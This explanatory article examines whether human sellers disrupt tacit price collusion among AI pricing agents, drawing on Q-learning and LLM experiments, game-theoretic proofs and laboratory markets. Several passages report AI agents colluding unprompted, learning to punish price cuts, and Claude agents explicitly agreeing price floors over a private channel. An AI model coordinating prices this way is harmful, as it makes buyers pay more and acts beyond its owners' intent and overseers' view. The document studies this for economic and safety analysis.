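# Mixed populations of humans and AI agents: whether human participants disrupt coordination among machines

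## What machine coordination is and why people might disrupt it

Machine coordination is uninstructed joint behaviour among AI agents that arises from their interaction or their similarity. Two pricing programs, each working only for its own shop, may both end up charging high prices. A fleet of navigation agents may send all its drivers down one road. Coordination can help outsiders, as when a common standard saves everybody trouble, or harm them, as when a common high price makes buyers pay more.

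Most experiments on machine coordination involve only machines, but actual markets and organisations still include people. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, predicts that some institutions will become hybrids of people and AI, and that others, where agents are faster or cheaper, will become agent-only. Machine-only experiments cannot settle whether the people who remain in the hybrids will disrupt machine coordination, leave it alone or join in.

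### Three forms of coordination

Tacit collusion is the form of coordination that economists have studied most. Sellers keep prices above the competitive level, which is the price that results when every seller considers only the current round. They do this without any agreement, usually because each expects undercutting to bring retaliation later. The higher price therefore lasts only while the sellers watch one another and respond.

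Agents can also make the same choice just because they are alike. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to act the same way, even when they can't see each other. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a programming project, 18 of them gave the same name to their branch, a separate line of work on the code. The shared name did no harm. In another test, the agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They jammed it with 30 automated requests a second, although nobody profited from the jam and no threat kept it going. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

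A convention is a choice worth making because others make it, such as driving on the right. In *Human-machine social systems*, a review of research on groups of people and machines, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) treat conventions as one kind of coordination problem, in which people benefit from matching others, and avoiding crowds as another, in which they benefit from differing. Nobody has to punish those who break a convention, because failing to match others already leaves them worse off. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects AI agents that bargain for different owners to establish conventions as well as prices, mostly in exchanges that no person will see.

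A person affects each kind of coordination differently. Undercutting a collusive price can weaken the machines' incentive to maintain it. Taking the empty road slightly relieves the crowded one, even if the machines' choices don't change. A person who drives on the left when everyone else drives on the right will cause an accident without changing the convention, because changing it requires other people to switch too.

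### A market with two sellers

A small market shows how a threat can sustain a price. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make, at whole-number prices. Each of 60 buyers buys one unit from the cheaper seller and will pay at most 4. If the prices are equal, the buyers split evenly between the sellers.

If both sellers charge 4, the price a monopolist would choose, each serves 30 buyers and earns 120. A seller who drops to 3 while the other stays at 4 gets all 60 buyers and earns 180. Anyone who looks only at the current round will therefore undercut, the other will answer, and prices will fall. At 1 the fall stops for good: each seller earns 30, a price of 0 would bring in nothing, and any higher price would lose every buyer. (At 2 a seller earns 60 whether it stays or undercuts, so 2 is a shaky resting place.)

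Now let the two meet again and again, and suppose they follow a simple rule: charge 4, but if anybody undercuts, both charge 1 for one round and then go back to 4. Whether the rule deters undercutting depends on how much a seller cares about the next round. The discount factor, written $\delta$, measures this: money one round away is worth $\delta$ times as much as money now, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Restraint earns 120 now and 120 in the next round. Undercutting earns 180 now and 30 in the next round, after which both paths are the same. Restraint is at least as good when

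$$120 + 120\delta \ge 180 + 30\delta,$$

that is, when $\delta \ge 2/3$. The undercutter has a reason to sit through the punishment too, since a price of 1 earns 30 in that round and anything higher earns nothing. A harsher rule works on less patient sellers. If a single undercut meant a price of 1 for ever, a discount factor of 0.4 would be enough.

This arithmetic requires each seller to see the other's price, give enough weight to later rounds, and be able to count on the other to punish and then forgive. The sellers don't have to talk to each other or be human.

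### What machines do among themselves

Economists knew that logic long before they had pricing software. The newer finding is that software arrives at something like it unaided. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed this for Q-learning, a method by which an algorithm learns, by trial and error, the long-run value of each action in each situation. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. After choosing action $a$ in situation $s$, earning profit $\pi$ and arriving in situation $s'$, it changes the one cell it has just used:

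$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate. The algorithm usually takes the action with the highest value in the table. Otherwise it picks at random to learn about the other actions, and it does this less often over time.

In the experiment, a situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations and the table had 3,375 cells. The algorithms learned by self-play, meaning they played only against other algorithms, never people. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and measured profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive outcome and 100% is full monopoly. Average profit was 85% with two algorithms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

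High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a program that has learned badly may also charge too much. So once the algorithms had finished learning, the economists forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, both prices stayed low for a while, and in most cases they returned to their earlier level after five to seven rounds. The algorithm forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases. Algorithms without memory, which cannot punish a rival's price cut, set prices close to the competitive level.

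Some doubt remains about how general this is. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews work by den Boer and colleagues and by Abada and Lambin, who argue that such results can arise because the algorithms experiment too little. The dispute matters for mixed markets, where some sellers are people deciding for themselves. Algorithms that have learned to punish undercutting will retaliate against a person who undercuts them, but algorithms that stopped exploring too soon may not respond. A more practical objection was that, with typical settings, the algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, and few firms would wait that long.

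Large language models removed that obstacle because they are already trained on text and don't need long training in a particular market. An LLM agent uses a large language model to make its decisions. It reads instructions in ordinary language and a record of past rounds, writes notes to itself and sets a price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on GPT-4 into the same kind of market for 300 rounds, told each to maximise long-run profit, and let them communicate only through their prices. Neither agent was told that its competitor was a computer. Prices rose above the competitive level quickly and consistently.

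The wording of the instructions strongly affected prices. Agents whose instructions repeated the aim of long-run profit earned close to monopoly profits. Agents told that a price below the competitor's usually sells more charged markedly less, though still more than the competitive price. In the plans they wrote between rounds, agents with the first wording mentioned avoiding price wars more often. To test whether these plans affected pricing, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup, while a sentence about undercutting lowered them by about as much. Agents also lowered their prices after a competitor's cut and raised them after a competitor's increase, which is consistent with a scheme of reward and punishment. In the August 2026 version of the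 paper, the main result also holds for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4.

Since then the finding has spread to other models and other kinds of competition. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), where firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price, GPT-4 firms held average prices 12% to 32% above the one-round equilibrium, mainly because the leading firms cut back their output. How many sellers it takes to spoil the effect depends heavily on the model. Patient LLM agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) priced 22% above the competitive level with two sellers and 36% with three, but only 11% with four and 3% with five. Lee ran four-seller markets with the cheapest models of four providers and found no such fading for two of them. Markets of Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini markets 72%, DeepSeek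 markets 24% and GPT markets none. (The GPT sellers were hardly competing, though: their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.)

Coordination among machines also varies in stability. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), the baseline agents colluded only on average, and their prices were unsteady. After an automatic procedure improved their instructions round by round, the agents held prices steady and carried the skill over to markets they had not seen.

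In August 2026, Anthropic tested larger groups of three to eight Claude agents, each pursuing its own profit with identical costs. Given a private channel, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. Tangermann reported in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that Claude also formed a cartel when told to maximise profit in a vending machine test. An explicit agreement goes beyond tacit collusion, although here too no person had asked for one. Without the channel, Anthropic's agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. This result is harder to interpret because sellers with identical costs would also match prices to the penny under fierce competition, and Anthropic describes the pattern as collusion without giving the margins.

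### Why people might break it, and why they might join in

None of these markets included a person. People might disrupt coordination among machines because they undercut prices, vary their behavior, override machines' decisions and hold out.

Han, Huffman and Liu, cited by Fish and colleagues, asked managers how they would set prices and then looked at what the managers did. Those with lower scores on cognitive skill favoured undercutting, overestimated what it would earn them, and in practice charged less and got into more price wars. Managers with high scores preferred to keep prices up. So only some people have this disruptive habit, and at least in this case it is a mistake that loses them money. Groups of people also seem worse than algorithms at keeping prices up. Calvano and colleagues quote a survey of laboratory experiments which found tacit collusion often with two human sellers,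 rarely with three and almost never with four or more. They add that in later experiments some groups of three or four people did about as well as the algorithms.

Variation harms coordination even when nobody means to compete. If one seller in the two-seller market slips to a price of 3 at random in one of every twenty high-price rounds, but otherwise plays along, including in punishment rounds, the other seller needs a discount factor of about 0.80, instead of 0.67, for restraint to be worthwhile. At one slip in ten rounds, it needs about 0.99, and at slightly higher rates no amount of patience is enough. Each slip leaves the restrained seller with no buyers in that round, and the possibility of slips makes the reward for restraint less certain. A longer punishment would be a stronger deterrent, but the sellers would suffer it after every accidental slip.

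Overriding is a variation caused by something outside the market. An owner who has delegated pricing to an algorithm takes the decision back, perhaps because of a bad week or a complaint. To the other algorithms, this looks like a rival suddenly changing its pricing rule. The nearest machine-only experiment is a test in which Calvano and colleagues let one seller enter and leave the market at random. This hindered collusion more than any other change they made to the basic market. The profit measure fell below 60%, and punishments became so mild that price cuts were often profitable, but prices stayed far from competitive. The seller who came and went was also an algorithm, so the test is evidence about irregular participation rather than about people as such.

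The habit relevant to conventions is holding out, where some people keep their own choice after everyone around them has switched. A group that does this whatever the others do is called a committed minority. If it is large enough, the rest may adopt its choice.

Irregular behaviour can also help coordination. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe experiments in which bots that acted with a little randomness helped groups of people solve a coordination problem faster, because the randomness moved the groups out of poor arrangements. Irregular human behaviour could similarly help machines that are all stuck in one queue.

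People might instead learn to cooperate with the algorithms, especially if an algorithm punishes every price cut and then resumes cooperating. In the two-seller market, a person who undercuts earns 180 and then 30, or 210 over two rounds, against 240 for keeping the price at 4, and may well notice this after a few attempts. This is easier to learn with machines because they are more predictable and persistent than human rivals. According to a review by Tsvetkova and colleagues, experiments have found that markets mixing people with Q-learning algorithms can be more collusive than markets with only people. But the review also notes that people tend to be more selfish, less cooperative and more exploitative when they know they face a machine. Theory about manual sellers (people who set prices themselves rather than delegating to an algorithm) and laboratory results from mixed markets both bear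 on which tendency is stronger.

### Number, share, speed and independence

"Keeping people in the market" can mean several things, and a market can have plenty of one and none of another.

The absolute number of people matters where a single participant can affect everyone. In the simple market, if one person charges 3 and nine algorithms charge 4, that person takes all 60 buyers. The effect is smaller, but still present, when products differ somewhat. In Lee's four-seller market, one seller who cuts its price from the monopoly level of about 2.05 to 1.50 raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and lowers the profit of each of the other three to 0.08, roughly what they would earn under full competition.

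When each participant meets only a few others at a time, as on a road, the effect of human participants depends on the AI share, the fraction of participants whose decisions AI agents make. The number of people alone doesn't determine that share, because one person makes up a third of a group of three but less than 1% of a group of three hundred.

Whether a person can disrupt coordination among algorithms depends partly on speed. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging layer of the economy in which agents transact and coordinate at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. If algorithms reprice every second and a person reprices once an hour, the person's price stays fixed for 3,600 of the algorithms' rounds. The algorithms can match an undercut almost at once, so the person has hardly any time to earn the 180 and hardly any reason to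 try. Fast repricing also makes the algorithms discount the next round's profit less, because that round is only a second away.

Independence from AI advice is the hardest of the four to observe. A shopkeeper who types in every price by hand counts as a human seller, but if a pricing assistant chooses those prices, the shopkeeper adds no new source of decisions to the market. Ten shopkeepers who accept one assistant's suggestions may behave more like ten copies of a model than like ten people. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that people tend to trust advice from an algorithm more than advice from another person or a crowd, although they may avoid algorithmic advice when it threatens their control over the decision or when they do not understand it.

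## How one manual seller can break high prices among algorithms

Economic theory is most useful for studying how the number of people matters, because a market with one person in it is simple enough to analyse exactly. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) examines a market where AI agents keep prices high until one seller starts setting prices by hand. The price usually falls, and with many sellers it falls almost to the competitive level, but with two sellers it may hardly move. The effect also depends on which seller switches to manual pricing, what the AI agents know, and whether all sellers set prices at the same time.

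### The model

There are $N$ sellers of identical goods that cost nothing to make. In each of $T$ rounds, the sellers simultaneously choose prices between 0 and 1 in steps of $1/K$ (hundredths when $K=100$). The seller with the lowest price makes the round's only sale and earns that price. Sellers who tie for the lowest price split the money. The market price is the lowest price in each round, averaged over all rounds. A monopolist would charge 1. In a single round, competition drives the price to within two steps of 0, so 0 serves as the competitive price.

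A strategy is a rule, chosen in advance, that turns the history of play into a price or odds over prices. Collina and colleagues assume that the AI agents' strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that no seller could raise its average profit by more than an amount on the order of $1/T$ by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs. (If the equilibrium had to be exact, no high price could last. No seller has a reason to keep its price high in a known final round, so none has a reason to in the round before it, and so on back to the start.) They assume equilibrium because developers train or prompt such agents to maximise long-run profit. Equilibria of this kind exist for every market price from 0 to 1, so the assumption doesn't determine the price.

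The manual seller drops the AI agent's strategy and plays a no-regret strategy instead. Regret compares what a seller earned with what the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices:

$$R(T) = \max_{p} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p, q_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p_t, q_t).$$

Here $p_t$ is the seller's price in round $t$, $q_t$ the rivals' prices in that round, and $u$ the resulting profit. A strategy is no-regret if $R(T)/T$ shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, whatever the rivals do.

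Suppose ten sellers all charge 1, so each earns 0.10 a round. A seller who had charged 0.99 against those same rival prices would have earned 0.99 a round. Staying at 1 therefore adds 0.89 of regret every round, so a no-regret seller can't stay there. It undercuts because regret is calculated from the prices rivals actually charged, ignoring how they would have reacted to a price of 0.99.

### How much of the high price a threat can save

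The simplest way to hold the price at 1 is for every AI agent to charge 1 until somebody charges less, and then to charge 0 forever. A manual seller soon charges less, so the price drops to 0 and stays there.

A milder threat can also deter undercutting, so one undercutter need not always destroy a high price. In the warm-up case of Collina and colleagues, the agents charge 1 until somebody goes lower and then charge about $1/N$. While everyone charges 1, each seller earns $1/N$ a round. After an undercut, the undercutter can do no better than price just below $1/N$ and make every sale, which earns slightly less than $1/N$ a round. The undercutter therefore gains only in the round of the undercut, and over a long game that gain averages out to almost nothing.

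A manual seller also triggers this threat, then learns to charge just below $1/N$. With ten sellers, the market price falls from 1 to about 0.10. The manual seller earns about as much as before, and the nine AI agents earn nothing. The agents would earn more by undercutting the manual seller, but their strategies are already set, and a Nash equilibrium doesn't require that carrying out a threat be in the punisher's interest.

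Random prices save more. The punisher needs to hold the undercutter's profit to $1/N$ while keeping prices as high as possible, and it can do so by drawing its price from what auction theorists call an equal-revenue distribution. The chance that its price is above $p$ is $1/(Np)$, for any $p$ between $1/N$ and 1, with the remaining probability of $1/N$ on a price of exactly 1. A manual seller who charges $p$ then makes the sale with probability $1/(Np)$ and earns $1/N$ on average, whatever $p$ is. A slight tilt in the odds makes the price just below 1 the best of them all, so the manual seller learns to charge that. The market price is now the average of the punisher's random price:

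$$\frac{1}{N} + \int_{1/N}^{1} \frac{1}{Np}\,dp = \frac{1+\ln N}{N}.$$

Only one AI agent punishes, and the rest keep charging 1. If all $N-1$ AI agents drew random prices, the lowest draw would set a far lower market price. With ten sellers, the manual seller earns 0.10 a round, the punisher earns 0.23, and the other eight earn nothing.

The market price after one seller goes manual therefore depends on the threat that held it up:

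| Number of sellers | Threat to charge 0 | Threat to charge $1/N$ | Random punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

### Why large markets cannot do better

Collina and colleagues prove that even more sophisticated threats can't keep prices high when a typical seller, meaning one in the lower half by profit, switches to manual pricing. After the switch, the market price is at most on the order of $(1+\ln N)/N$.

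The proof is easiest to follow for the seller with the lowest profit. All the sellers together earn at most 1 a round, so this seller earns at most $1/N$. In equilibrium, the seller can't earn more by changing strategy, even by switching to a no-regret strategy. Its profit after going manual, $c$, is therefore also at most about $1/N$.

A low profit for a no-regret seller is evidence about the rivals' prices. Take any price $p$. If all the rivals had charged more than $p$ in more than a fraction $c/p$ of the rounds, a fixed price of $p$ would have earned more than $c$, and the seller would have regret. So high rival prices must have been rare, and adding up over all values of $p$ limits the average:

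$$\text{market price} \;\le\; \int_0^1 \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{p}\right) dp \;=\; c\left(1+\ln\frac{1}{c}\right).$$

Putting in $c = 1/N$ gives $(1+\ln N)/N$ again, exactly what the random punishment achieves.

That inequality doesn't depend on the number of rivals, which makes high prices harder for the algorithms to sustain in larger markets. A no-regret seller always earns a certain part of the market's revenue. If the market price is 0.50, the seller must earn at least 0.19 a round, whether it has one rival or 99. When 100 equal sellers all charge 1, each earns 0.01. If the price were 0.50 after one of them switched to manual pricing, the switch would have multiplied that seller's profit by at least 19, so the AI agents' strategies could not have been an equilibrium.

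The figures in the table are exact ceilings when the lowest-profit seller switches, which covers every seller in a market that divides profit equally. A seller just below the median might earn as much as $2/N$, and there the published proof gives a looser ceiling of $(2\ln N+4)/N$. That is 0.13 with 100 sellers but 0.86 with ten, so in a middling market with unequal profits the guarantee is weak. (With two sellers, only the lower earner counts as typical, and the figure of 0.85 stands.)

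The proof assumes only that each owner does at least as well with the AI agent as by pricing manually with a no-regret strategy. This condition is weaker than equilibrium, and roughly what one would expect if owners had chosen their agents sensibly. It also implies that the person who breaks the high price gains almost nothing by it. Collina and colleagues suggest that people may price manually anyway because they distrust the tools, or because regulators press them to avoid collusion.

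### Two sellers are a special case

A fall from 1 to 0.85 is modest, and earlier work had shown that high prices in two-seller markets are hard to break. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) show that if one seller commits to any no-regret algorithm and the other then chooses the strategy that earns it the most, prices end up close to the monopoly level. This happens even though neither strategy contains a threat and both sellers are trying to maximise their own revenue.

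This can happen with the random prices described above. Suppose the optimising seller holds the no-regret seller to an average profit of $c$. The optimising seller then earns $c\ln(1/c)$, which is highest at $c = 1/e$. At that point each seller earns about 0.37 and the market price averages $2/e$, or about 0.74. Prices stay high without any punishment because a learner that keeps seeing high prices keeps charging them, and the optimising seller can make plenty of sales by pricing just below the learner.

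Whether that counts as collusion depends partly on the definition. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any price above the competitive level, but notes work by Hartline that treats some such prices as uncompetitive behaviour by a single seller. The label makes no difference to buyers, but it matters somewhat when asking whether people disrupt machine coordination, because in this two-seller market a no-regret person is one of the two parties keeping the price up.

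### Several manual sellers

With two or more manual sellers, Collina and colleagues no longer need to assume anything about the AI agents. Call the number of manual sellers $M$ and the market price $D$. All the sellers together earn $D$ a round, so at least one of the manual sellers earns no more than $D/M$. The inequality for a no-regret seller then gives

$$D \le \frac{D}{M}\left(1+\ln\frac{M}{D}\right), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad D \le \frac{M}{e^{M-1}}.$$

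Two manual sellers hold the average price to at most 0.74, three to 0.41 and five to 0.09. With ten it is about 0.001.

In a market where the seller with the lowest price makes every sale, a few manual sellers who compete with one another limit the price, however many AI agents they face. Five manual sellers keep the price at or below 0.09 whether they face five AI agents (an AI share of 50%) or 5,000 (99.9%). The limit holds whether or not the AI agents are in equilibrium, however clever they are, and however much the manual sellers were earning beforehand.

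The formula comes from auction theory. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the bid. If the item is worth 1 to each bidder, a winner who bids $b$ keeps $1-b$, just as a winning seller who charges $p$ keeps $p$, so low bids in the auction correspond to high prices in the market. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016) proved in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* that when no bidder could gain by changing to a fixed bid, revenue can be as low as $1-2/e$, or 26%, of the second-highest value. With two sellers, this corresponds to a price as high as 0.74. Under a stricter test, which also requires that no bidder could gain by replacing a particular bid with another whenever it was used, revenue never falls below the second-highest value. The gap between 0.74 and the competitive price therefore arises because the no-regret standard compares a seller's record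 only with fixed prices.

Prices reach the ceiling only if the manual sellers move together. Feldman and colleagues typically build their examples so that both bidders always bid the same amount. The proof by Collina and colleagues that the ceiling is attainable has the sellers draw their prices independently. That step needs correcting, because sellers who draw independently from fixed odds and have no regret are in a one-round equilibrium, where the price is close to 0. The result holds if the sellers instead follow the same sequence of prices. Two shopkeepers might do that by copying their prices from the same newsletter, but they have no obvious way to do it if they work separately. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also found that prices become competitive when sellers learn by a common type of no-regret method, which rarely picks a price with a poor average record. Manual sellers who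 act independently may therefore push the price well below the ceiling.

But more manual sellers don't always mean a lower price. Collina and colleagues construct a market in which the AI agents charge 0 for ever if exactly one seller undercuts them, but keep charging 1 if several undercut for the first time in the same round. One manual seller therefore brings the price down to 0, while two who start undercutting together can leave it at 0.74. The rule is contrived but not absurd, since an algorithm might treat one seller's price cut as a challenge and simultaneous cuts by several sellers as a change in the market.

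For $M=1$, the formula gives a ceiling of 1, which doesn't limit the price. This is consistent with the lower ceiling for one typical seller, which depends on two extra assumptions: that the AI agents are playing the equilibrium they settled on beforehand, and that the seller who leaves it wasn't earning an unusually large profit. If either assumption fails, a price near 1 can persist.

### When one manual seller changes nothing

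Suppose a market has at least three sellers, and one of them, the favourite, always charges one step less than 1 and makes every sale. The others charge 1, sell nothing, and threaten each other with a price of 0 if any of them goes lower, but they never respond to the favourite. This is an equilibrium because none of the others can gain from undercutting for more than one round. If the favourite's owner starts setting prices by hand, the best fixed price against rivals who always charge 1 is still one step below 1, so the market price doesn't change. If one of the other sellers had switched to manual pricing instead, it would have undercut and triggered the threatened price of 0.

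Collina and colleagues call this equilibrium pathological, and real sellers would be unlikely to accept having no sales for a competitor's benefit. More generally, a person disrupts a high price by taking sales that the arrangement denied them, so someone who already has most of the sales has few left to take.

What the AI agents know matters more in practice. So far they have kept to strategies chosen for a market of AI agents. Collina and colleagues show that if the agents instead learn which seller is manual and how that person plays, and then settle on new strategies, the price can stay near 1 for any number of sellers. The AI agents all charge 1 and punish one another for undercutting, but ignore the person, who charges just below 1 and makes every sale.

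The AI agents earn nothing under this arrangement, but with four or more sellers, a variant of it earns them a profit. One AI agent is free to compete with the person, using random high prices like those in the two-seller market, while the others keep their prices at 1 and deter each other from deviating. The AI agents' combined profit and the market price each stay above a fixed level however many sellers there are, so a market of 100 sellers works much like a market of two.

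These proofs show that high prices can survive, but profit-seeking agents might not reach those prices. The proofs also apply to only one manual seller. With two, the ceiling of 0.74 holds even if the AI agents know which sellers are people, because it doesn't depend on what the agents do. Adding a second person therefore matters more when the agents can recognise people.

Current pricing algorithms may not be able to adapt like this. Collina and colleagues note that an algorithm trained in advance usually keeps the same policy once it is in use, even if its training included some human behaviour. They think it possible that more capable LLM agents will detect a manual seller and adjust. An LLM agent that is given a record of past prices already has data it could use to do this.

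### Do people price without regret?

The model idealises the human seller. Collina and colleagues defend this by citing auction research in which Nekipelov and others modelled bidders the same way. A no-regret strategy can also be as simple as charging the price that would have done best so far, with a little hedging.

The theorems do not cover people who understand retaliation. A shopkeeper who works out that price cuts provoke price wars, and so stays at a price of 1 with nine algorithms, has regret of 0.89 a round, and the theorems put no limit on the price in that market. People probably differ in how well they understand retaliation. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi propose that playing well in repeated competition requires a shift from learning which actions were rewarded to forming beliefs about the opponent, and that not everybody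 makes this shift. In the laboratory markets of Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), prices with two sellers stayed level or rose as algorithms replaced people, which is consistent with the idea that people hold prices down.

Ordinary sloppiness weakens the effect too, especially in large markets. If a manual seller falls short of the best fixed price by 0.05 a round, the same argument applies with $c + 0.05$ in place of $c$. The ceiling rises from 0.33 to 0.43 with ten equal sellers, and from 0.06 to 0.23 with a hundred. Learning also takes time. A standard no-regret method that chooses among 100 prices, and can see what each of them would have earned, may need about 920 rounds to come within 0.05 in the worst case. For a shop that changes its price once a day, that is two and a half years. (Against rivals who behave predictably it would be much quicker.)

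### Different products and noisy demand

In the model, a seller who cuts the price by 0.01 wins the whole market. With four sellers at a price of 1, the undercutter's profit for that round rises from 0.25 to 0.99, almost four times as much. In Lee's four-seller market, where products differ, even a much deeper cut did not double the undercutter's profit. So a manual seller in that market has less to gain from undercutting, feels less regret at a high price, and does less damage to the other sellers.

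Buyers' habits also limit how much one manual seller can lower the prices people pay. If half of all buyers never compare shops and are spread evenly over ten sellers, the manual seller can serve only a tenth of those buyers. The other nine tenths pay whatever the algorithms charge. The theorems limit only the lowest price in the market, which would then be a poor guide to what buyers pay.

Demand in the model has no noise either, and sellers see one another's pricing odds and what any price would have earned on average. Real sellers have to infer much of this from sales. It is hard to say which side noise would help, because it could slow the manual seller's learning, but it could also lead an algorithm to mistake a bad week for a price cut and start punishing, or to miss a real price cut. Collina and colleagues list smoother demand, different products and different costs as the natural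 extensions of their model.

### What happens if the algorithm moves second

All sellers in the model set prices at the same time, so one who undercuts the others always gets at least one profitable round before they can respond. A fast algorithm that matches every price cut immediately removes that advantage. A person whose only rival is such an algorithm earns the most by charging the monopoly price, even if they care only about today's earnings.

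Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, analyse a more general version of this market. A slow seller can change its price only at the start of each period. An algorithmic seller can also respond partway through, and it commits to a rule for doing so that may last several periods. Under this rule, the slow seller makes a decent profit if it charges a high target price, but if it charges less, the algorithmic seller undercuts it before it can react. Brown and MacKay assume that the slow seller cares only about the current period, which would rule out high prices if both sellers set prices at the same time. Prices still rise well above the competitive level, and in some cases buyers end up worse off than under full collusion.

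The slow seller doesn't have to know that the algorithm exists. In an extension, it sees only its own prices and profits and nudges its price in whichever direction has been raising its profit. This habit leads to the competitive price when sellers set prices simultaneously. It leads to a higher price against a fast algorithm, because the algorithm drops its own price whenever the slow seller tries a lower one, and the slow seller concludes that price cuts don't attract many buyers. Brown and MacKay find that high prices are also possible with several slow rivals. This seriously qualifies the theorems of Collina and colleagues, because the same simple, short-sighted person who breaks high prices when everyone sets prices simultaneously can help to keep them up when the algorithm is faster.

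Matthew Leisten, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, also models people and algorithms in one market in *Algorithmic Competition, with Humans* (2024). Collina and colleagues note that their own agents respond to what sellers did in past rounds of a repeated game, whereas Leisten's algorithm sets its price according to the other sellers' prices in a game played once. Because the algorithm's reaction is built into its pricing rule, the model doesn't need a series of rounds in which a person triggers a punishment and learns from it.

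Models of this type can produce high prices without collusion. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, showed that simple rules that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices even when sellers behave competitively. In their later paper, they class Leisten's model among those where a seller commits to a rule but has no advantage in speed. They find that commitment alone can raise prices, but a disproportionate share of the profit goes to the rival who hasn't committed. If that rival is a person pricing by hand, they benefit from the algorithm's high price and have little reason to bring it down.

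## Laboratory markets with people and pricing algorithms

The theorems assume a particular kind of human seller. Several economists have studied how people actually behave by putting them in laboratory markets with pricing algorithms. Collina and colleagues cite three of these experiments as evidence that the mix of people and machines affects how much collusion a market can sustain, but the direction of the effect varied. In some markets people brought prices down, in others they learned to share a high price with the algorithm, and in one case adding an algorithm to a group of people made prices more competitive than they were among people alone.

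### Prices by number of people

Werner tested every mix of people and algorithms in markets with two and three sellers. The rules were the same as in the two-seller example at the start, with 60 simulated buyers, a competitive price of 1 and a monopoly price of 4. After each round the market had a 95% chance of continuing, which gave sellers the same reason to care about the future as a discount factor of 0.95. Each participant played three supergames (complete runs with the same partners), which lasted 25, 17 and 11 rounds, and met different people in each.

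The algorithms used Q-learning and trained in self-play. Werner ran 10 million training simulations for each market size and scored the algorithms on how much they earned and how often they had found the best response to their rivals. The score covered every possible situation, including those that never came up after training had settled, because people might well create them. The top scorer went into the experiment with its learning switched off, so people faced a fixed rule.

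The 313 participants were recruited through the University of Düsseldorf and took part online in 2021. They knew which sellers were algorithms, but not what rule the algorithms followed or how they had learned it. Some participants set no prices and instead received an algorithm's profits, so undercutting an algorithm took money from a person, just as undercutting a human seller did.

| Sellers | AI share | Average market price |
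|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0% | 2.48 |
| One person, one algorithm | 50% | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 100% | 3.97 |
| Three people | 0% | 1.86 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 33% | 1.32 |
| One person, two algorithms | 67% | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 100% | 2.26 |

In markets with two sellers, replacing one pricing algorithm with a person lowered the price from 3.97 to 2.61 (p < 0.01). Replacing the other algorithm as well had no detectable further effect (p = 0.84).

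In markets with three sellers, the price did not rise or fall steadily as algorithms replaced people. Two people and one algorithm charged less than three people did, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.07, with seven independent groups of each kind). Replacing a second person with an algorithm raised the price from 1.32 to 2.48 (p < 0.01). The one remaining person did not significantly lower the price compared with markets of three algorithms (p = 0.76). Werner had predicted in a preregistered plan that prices would rise with the share of algorithms.

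People also got better at keeping prices up. In markets with two people, the average price rose from 2.14 in the first supergame to 2.84 in the third, and in markets with three people it rose from 1.57 to 2.40. Three algorithms charged more than three people in the first two supergames (p < 0.01 in both), but not in the third (p = 0.98). The table's averages weight every round equally, and nearly half the rounds were in the first supergame, so the averages make people look more competitive than they eventually became. Werner also ran human markets for six supergames. Two algorithms still charged more than two people, but three algorithms again did not charge more than three people after the second supergame.

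### A rule that people can exploit

The algorithm that people faced had learned a version of win-stay lose-shift. It charged 4 if every seller had charged 4 in the previous round, or if every seller had charged 1. After almost any other combination it charged 1. The rule recurred across training runs. In two-seller markets, all of the 100 best-scoring algorithms had learned exactly this rule. In three-seller markets 26% had, and another 11% had learned a variant.

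When a person undercuts the algorithm, it drops its price to 1, and the person has to charge 1 for a round before it returns to 4. This is not obvious, and the person might instead try to restore high prices by charging 4 right away. The sellers' prices would then be 4 and 1, so the algorithm would charge 1 again, and it would keep doing so for as long as the person stayed at 4.

A person who has worked this out can choose between cooperating and a cycle of undercutting and resetting. With two algorithms in the market, cooperation at a price of 4 earns each seller 80 a round. If the person charges 3 while the algorithms charge 4, all 60 buyers buy from the person, who earns 180. In the next round everyone charges 1 and the person earns 20. The algorithms then go back to 4, and the person can undercut them again. The cycle earns the person an average of 100 a round, 20 more than cooperation.

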